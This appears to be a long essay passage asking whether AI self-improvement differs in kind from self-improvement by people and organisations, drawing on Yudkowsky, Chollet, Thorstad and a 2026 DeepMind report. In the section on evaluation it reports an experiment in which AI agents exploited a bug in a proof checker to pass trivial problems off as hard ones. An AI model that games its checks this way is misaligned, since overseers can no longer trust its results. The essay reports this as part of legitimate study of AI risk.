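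Shulman thinks competition would favour superorganisms, and that groups of them might combine into a single world government. Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, treats Shulman's paper as support for Yudkowsky's expectation that one powerful mind will soon rule the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated that idea.

### Creating and deleting test copies

The example with 1,000 changes would start and end 120,000 three-hour runs of a person. In many of them, the person would be confused or ill if Shulman is right about most changes. The original person could agree to this beforehand, and every copy would remember agreeing, but a copy facing deletion might want to withdraw, which volunteers in a clinical trial may do at any time.

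How bad deletion would be depends partly on what survival means. Some people would regard losing a three-hour copy as no worse than forgetting an evening, since the original carries on. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Just over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. But even if deletion is harmless, a copy that spends three hours in terror still suffers.

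This assumes that an emulation can feel anything. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that some digital minds might be sentient or have other claims to moral status, and that existing human norms would not always suit them. A detailed copy of a human brain would have a stronger claim than most software because, if a computer can produce experience at all, the copy would share whatever in the brain's workings produces it. Testing changes on emulated mice first would spare some people, but Sandberg and Bostrom expect that concern for animal welfare might eventually extend to emulated animals.

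A law could require researchers to keep every altered copy running. Each round of the experiment would add 1,000 people, and after a year about 24,000 would need computers to run on and something to do. Pausing the copies would take less computing power, but a pause may be little better than deletion for a copy that nobody ever restarts. Shulman considers the freedom to delete failed experiments "essential to make such explorations feasible". If he is right, giving test copies the protections that living volunteers have would remove much of the advantage in speed.

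## Whether the difference is fundamental

The table puts the seven questions to all nine cases. The last row is hypothetical, because nobody has emulated a person.

| Case | What changes? | Can the improver inspect it? | Can it undo a change? | How does anyone test it? | How long is a round? | Does a gain help with the next? | What stops or slows it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult training and drugs | Skills, brain chemistry | Hardly | Only by waiting | Controlled trials | Hours to years | Barely, apart from schooling | Gains are narrow or wear off |
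| Embryo selection | Which embryo is born | DNA yes, its workings no | No | Comparing adult siblings | About 25 years | Only once the child grows up | Weak prediction, few embryos, law |
| Self-observation | Habits of judgment; a model's activations | People: some reasons. Models: every number, few meanings | People: slowly. Models: yes | Comparing reports with choices or activations | No fixed round | It could, by showing what to change | Data without explanations |
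| Mills and Engelbart's laboratory | Routines, tools, staff | Partly | Partly | Output and defects; the laboratory's own use | Months to years | A little | Lost staff, lost funding, disputes |
| Chip industry | Chips, design tools | Yes | Designs yes, factories no | Simulation, then manufacture | About 2 years | Yes, but people do the research | Ideas get harder to find |
| EURISKO and the Gödel machine | Their own code | Yes | Yes | Simulation and self-scoring; proof | Hours for EURISKO | A little | Good edits and useful proofs are scarce |
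| Self-editing agents | Mostly the scaffold | Scaffold yes, weights no | Yes | Benchmark problems | Hours | Sometimes | Fixed models and fixed tests |
| Anthropic | Code, tools, the next model | Code yes, weights barely | Yes | Benchmarks, staff judgment | Months | Yes, by a disputed amount | Computing power, checking, choosing directions |
| Emulated person | Simulated brain connections | Every number, few meanings | Yes | Repeated tests on copies | Weeks | Perhaps | Tangled parts, ethics |

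In the table, software differs most clearly from people in how easily changes can be undone. Ease of inspection doesn't separate the two as clearly, since chip engineers understand their designs far better than anyone understands a language model's weights. The quickest self-enhancement loops also make the smallest changes.

### The argument for a difference in kind

People can improve almost everything they think with except the brain itself, whereas a program has no part that is off limits to it. It can read and change its own code and weights, run a copy to see whether the change helped, and undo the change if it didn't. The improved version then makes the next round of improvements.

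This argument builds on the contrast between a growing human culture and a nearly fixed brain. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking a system gets from the thinking it puts into improving itself. Suppose a program spends 100 days redesigning itself and becomes 10% faster at all its work. It can now do the same amount of thinking, including work on its next redesign, in about 91 days. A person who spends 100 days building a better filing system finds papers faster but still reads them with the same brain.

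### Organisations that already improve themselves

Good's argument doesn't depend on the designer being software. Many companies have long been better at design than any one person. Anyone who expects an AI to improve explosively once it passes human ability therefore has to explain why those companies haven't.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a 2012 LessWrong essay, argues this point by counting an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. Many organisations are then better than any individual at pursuing their own goals. They also try to become more capable by hiring analysts, buying computing power and paying for AI research. The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) described corporations as artificial creatures that already act as intelligent agents in society. He thought a robot takeover was very unlikely and wanted more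 attention paid to making corporations behave responsibly.

The LessWrong essay quotes a reply from Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the institute where Yudkowsky worked. He said that organisations consist of people, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. The essay responds that many organisations already own warehouses full of computers. That response was weak in 2012, when the computers could store data and calculate but could not do the research. It is much stronger for a company whose computers write most of its code.

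AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* replies instead that corporations can far exceed any individual, but only on work that divides into many human-sized pieces. Yudkowsky's example is a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who discussed their moves online, guided by four chess masters. The game shows that, on some problems, adding more people is a poor substitute for one more capable mind. However, it is only one game, and the players chose their moves by voting, which is not the best way to run a team.

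Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that companies show little interest in improving how they think. Very few, for instance, run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. This lack of interest may explain why most companies don't improve much, but Engelbart's laboratory was very interested in improving itself and still stalled.

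One improvement in a company can lead to another, although some people deny this. The programmers who develop Eclipse, a program for writing software, use Eclipse to do it, much as Engelbart's staff wrote NLS in NLS. The difference between a company and an AI may therefore be one of degree, but a difference of degree can have drastic effects. If each improvement leads to 0.9 further ones on average, a single improvement produces a total of 10, including itself. At 0.99 the total is 100, and at 1.01 it grows without limit. A company at 0.9 would therefore level off and an AI at 1.01 would keep improving, even though the two rates differ by only 12%.

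Organisations are therefore good evidence that a system can improve itself, even recursively, without explosive growth. They don't show whether an AI would be above or below 1.

### Civilisation as the self-improving system

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence lies mainly outside the brain. A human brain depends on a human body and upbringing, and might not survive more than a few days in an octopus's body. Children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language with a few thousand words and no writing. On this view, most of our ability to solve problems is in books, machines and institutions.

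Chollet concludes that civilisation is the system that improves itself, and has long done so. Better brains, human or artificial, would improve one part of that system, and the other parts would then limit progress. He thinks progress is linear overall, with physics, for example, advancing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Human Go players learn from masters and from a huge collection of recorded games, and no one could reach championship level by working the game out alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and overtook all that knowledge in three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between this and learning to reason in general. But there is at least a large practical difference, because Go has exact rules and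 a clear winner, so the program could easily test its ideas in millions of games, which nobody can do with a cancer treatment.

Chollet also argued that if intelligence were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are nearly the same. A chimpanzee could use the same reasoning to conclude, from the limited achievements of the cleverest chimpanzees, that nobody would ever walk on the Moon.

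Yudkowsky and Chollet disagree most clearly over Chollet's claim that brains were never much of a bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that AI might progress 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that would require only about 2% of the work to be limited by something other than thought. This seems optimistic, even if the researchers switched to smaller and quicker experiments. But if a fifth of the work were limited in this way, progress would still be about five times as fast, so Chollet's claim looks wrong too.

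Yudkowsky answers the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially by pointing to world GDP, which has done so. He broadly accepts that science has advanced linearly in recent decades, and blames bureaucracy. World GDP does refute the claim, but at 3% a year it takes 23 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains one person's influence on history, but disagrees that progress is linear. He thinks science has been speeding up because its results become tools for more science. For example, quantum physics helped people build computers, which now simulate physics. He expects this to continue, mostly through better tools rather than simulated geniuses. He also thinks a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than ours.

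Language models complicate Chollet's argument in a way that was less obvious in 2017. If most human intelligence is in culture, a model trained on a large part of everything people have written starts with much of that intelligence.

### Whether rapid growth would last

David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has shown that growth would stay fast for long enough. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI could come close to human intelligence. But many things grow quickly for a while and then slow down. In 1960, a well-known model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

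Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are made, just as fishing in a pond gets harder once the easy fish are caught. He attributes this to the problems rather than the researchers, so AI researchers would face it too. He also doubts that more computing power brings a proportionate rise in intelligence. A leading chip had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. However, a gain that is linear on one scale, such as chess ratings, can be exponential on another.

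Thorstad then questions the evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which every step of the induction depends on. Chalmers's main example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and helped invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of a field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing and designed no computers.

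In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. Thorstad leaves room for the weak version by accepting that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. His objection is strongest against growth through many orders of magnitude, but a few quick doublings could be enough to cause serious trouble.

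AI systems that do research might also make up for harder problems by working in greater numbers. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mainly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) draw a comparison with the chip industry, which took more than four decades to increase its research effort 18-fold. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines more spending, better chips and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, 18 times as many AI researchers could be run after about 15 months, or after nearly two years if spending stopped growing and only chips and software improved. The extra researchers would still need experiments, which may not get cheaper as quickly.

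It is disputed whether 18 copies would contribute as much as 18 researchers. In an online discussion of his paper, Kirk-Giannini imagines copying Ava, a talented engineer. A company that keeps hiring eventually has to take less talented people, while every copy of Ava is as good as the first. A critic replied that a company full of Avas would be a "groupthink factory", because she would never argue with herself. The critic accepted that the first few copies would each add about as much as Ava does, but expected diminishing returns after that.

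Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* partly supports Thorstad, who criticises a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Ord's lower limit on the generation time would prevent intelligence from becoming infinite, but not the very rapid growth before that.

### Networks that nobody can edit by hand

Another objection is that nobody can read a trained neural network's weights the way they can read a program. If future AIs are neural networks, the argument from reading one's own code seems to fail.

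A model, like a brain, is enormous and hard to understand. But a model is easy to copy, and people wrote its training procedure, whereas nobody wrote the procedure by which a child's brain develops.

So the objection does refute the idea that an AI could understand every part of itself and improve without trial and error. But an AI could still alter a thousand copies of a network and keep the best, or design a new network and train it. The case for a fundamental difference therefore depends less on self-knowledge than on how easily an AI can use trial and error, and trial and error depends on good tests.

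### Genetic, cultural and cooperative improvement

Genewein and colleagues compare AI with human history by sorting recursive self-improvement into three kinds. Genetic improvement changes the design itself. For people this means DNA, and for an AI it means code, network architecture, training methods and chips. Cultural improvement, which they also call memetic, comes from saved results such as books, proofs, software and notes, which spare others from repeating the work. Cooperative improvement comes from dividing up tasks. Even with plenty of physics books, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had spent his days farming. Cooperative improvement is recursive only if the time and resources that specialisation frees go into further improvement.

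Human genes change slowly, so people have mostly relied on culture and cooperation to improve. AI systems, according to the report, have "fine-grained and rapid access to modifying their genetic setup". Genetic improvement could therefore matter much more for them than it has for humans since our species appeared. In this scheme, embryo selection is an attempt to speed up genetic improvement in people, schooling is cultural improvement, and much of the consultants' work for the Indian mills was cooperative improvement.

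The boundary between genes and culture is also weaker for AI, because a company can train a new model on what its predecessor learned.

AI's advantage in the cooperative kind is less clear. Today's groups of agents are mostly the same general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues say these groups gain mainly from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation, and that this may or may not change.

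They list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow with more or better computing power:

- Input and output are faster. A language model can take in several books in seconds.
- Thinking can speed up, through faster chips or more of them.
- Working memory can be much larger, and a model can memorise a large part of the internet.
- A mind can move from one computer to another, or run on several at once.
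- Anyone with access can copy a mind exactly, including everything it has learned, and can save, pause or restore it.
- Copies can share what they learn directly, even by averaging the changes that each one's training would make to the weights.

None of the six is self-understanding. Genewein and colleagues do say that the most distinctive thing about AI is that we know its full code, but in their list the code matters because people can copy, move and speed up what it describes. They also mention disadvantages for AI. Biological brains might use less energy for the same work, and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that slow communication forces people to develop deep, compact ideas about the world, which an AI with fast connections might never need.

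A related doubt is that AI trained on human writing might be unable to form concepts that people don't already have. They call this the abstraction barrier, and suggest that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity. The barrier would limit cultural improvement most. The same report mentions that AI has produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof is new, but people had already defined the equations and posed the question, so it is only partial evidence against the barrier.

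### When tests stop working

Fast access to every part of a system is useful only if someone can tell which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. A powerful search quickly exhausts what a fixed set of tests can measure and then begins to exploit their flaws.

In one experiment, a group of AI agents tried to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents learned of the bug and began to do the same. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters.

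Mathematical ability is supposed to be easy to test, because a computer can check a proof. Testing general intelligence above the human level is much harder, since people can no longer supply the right answers or judge the results quickly enough. AI could help by writing new tests, but someone would have to check them. Evaluators could instead judge a system by its progress on open scientific problems, which is harder to fake. But results would be rare and slow to arrive, which would slow each round of improvement.

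People and companies can also improve a measure without improving what it is meant to track. Memory training improved scores on memory tasks, and a manager can meet a sales target by annoying customers. Speed makes this problem worse for an AI, because an AI can try more changes in a day than a company tries in years and so finds the flaws in a test much sooner.

### Which limits bind whom

Some limits apply to any system, whatever it is made of. Gödel's theorem limits what anyone can prove. Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Good ideas become harder to find. Claims about the physical world also need to be tested there, and a crop takes a season to grow however fast the researcher thinks.

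These limits are rarely a good guide to how capable a system can become. Proving that every move in a chess game is perfect would take an impossibly long search, but programs don't need such a proof to play far better than any person. The need for physical tests probably matters most in practice, since it affects chips and medicine much more than software.

Other limits depend on what the system is made of, which affects how long each round of improvement takes and whether anyone can copy the system or undo a change. These limits constrain people most and software least, though a new model still takes months to train. Organisations are in between, because they can copy a manual or a machine but not the employee who knows how to use it.

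People choose the remaining limits. Governments restrict the selection and editing of embryos, while software developers can test and delete as many versions of a program as they like. Ord mentions restrictions that could apply to self-improving AI, including a monthly cap on gains in ability, compulsory pauses at certain levels and bans on some methods. Genewein and colleagues warn that competition between countries could override attempts to slow down.

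Part of the gap between people and AI therefore comes from what people allow. It would narrow if governments limited experiments on AI as strictly as they limit experiments on embryos, or if people came to believe that test copies of a program deserved similar protection.

### Three meanings of "fundamental"

People, companies and programs have no fundamental difference if "fundamental" means logical, because the limits on proof apply equally to all three. A program can hold a complete copy of its own code, but no theorem implies that it will understand the code or that a person could never understand a brain.

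If "fundamental" means imposed by biology, the difference is large. Nobody can copy an adult brain, restore it to last week's state or run it at ten times its normal speed. But these limits come from the biological medium rather than from having a human mind, since an emulated person would have most of the same advantages as an AI. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, disputes even this limit. He expects people, whom he calls "recursively self-improving organic robots", to rewrite their own genetic source code. Nothing in biology rules that out, but if the changes were made in embryos, each generation would still take decades.

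If a "fundamental" difference means one in what systems can do in practice in 2026, the answer is mixed. Self-editing agents can undo and repeat their experiments in ways that no person can, but their gains have levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Anthropic is improving its models faster than before, but it is an organisation of people as well as software. The answer could change more quickly for this meaning than for the others, perhaps within months of a new model or a better way to test one.

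Much of the disagreement comes from people using "fundamental" in different ways. Chollet's critics are mostly talking about what a mind could do because it runs on a computer, while Chollet is describing how every self-improving system has behaved so far. Both can be right, because a system might have all the advantages of software and still meet the bottlenecks that slowed earlier self-improving systems.

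### People and firms that use AI

The comparison between people, organisations and AI assumes that they are separate. In his AI safety video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles assumes for simplicity that corporations don't use AI, because otherwise the problem becomes recursive. That was a reasonable way to keep the video short, but it excludes the companies that use AI, which now matter most.

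In a 2008 essay, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It would keep the tools to itself, put all its effort into improving them and eventually be able to dominate most industries. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes the essay and Hanson's comparison of UberTool with Engelbart's laboratory. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough, because they left the users' brains unchanged. An AI company avoids this objection to the extent that AI does its thinking.

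Such a company can add and upgrade AI workers quickly, but people still have to decide which results to trust. Suppose a manager receives a 1,000-word report from each of 1,000 agents every day. At 250 words a minute, the manager could read only 12% of them in eight hours. The manager can ask another AI to summarise the rest, but then has to decide whether to trust the summaries.

Whether an individual escapes the limits depends on whether their tools count as part of them. Engelbart counts the tools, so by his standard someone with a good AI assistant has enhanced themselves a great deal. But if they lose the assistant, they are left with the abilities they had before, or weaker ones if they have stopped practising. A company differs because its software is part of it in much the same way as its staff and routines are.

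Genewein and colleagues consider a definition of superintelligence that would mark the end of this partnership. A system would qualify if it did as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. A company that ran on such a system would no longer be limited by its employees' brains, because it would not need them for thinking. Genewein and colleagues decided against this definition, partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, even though someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.
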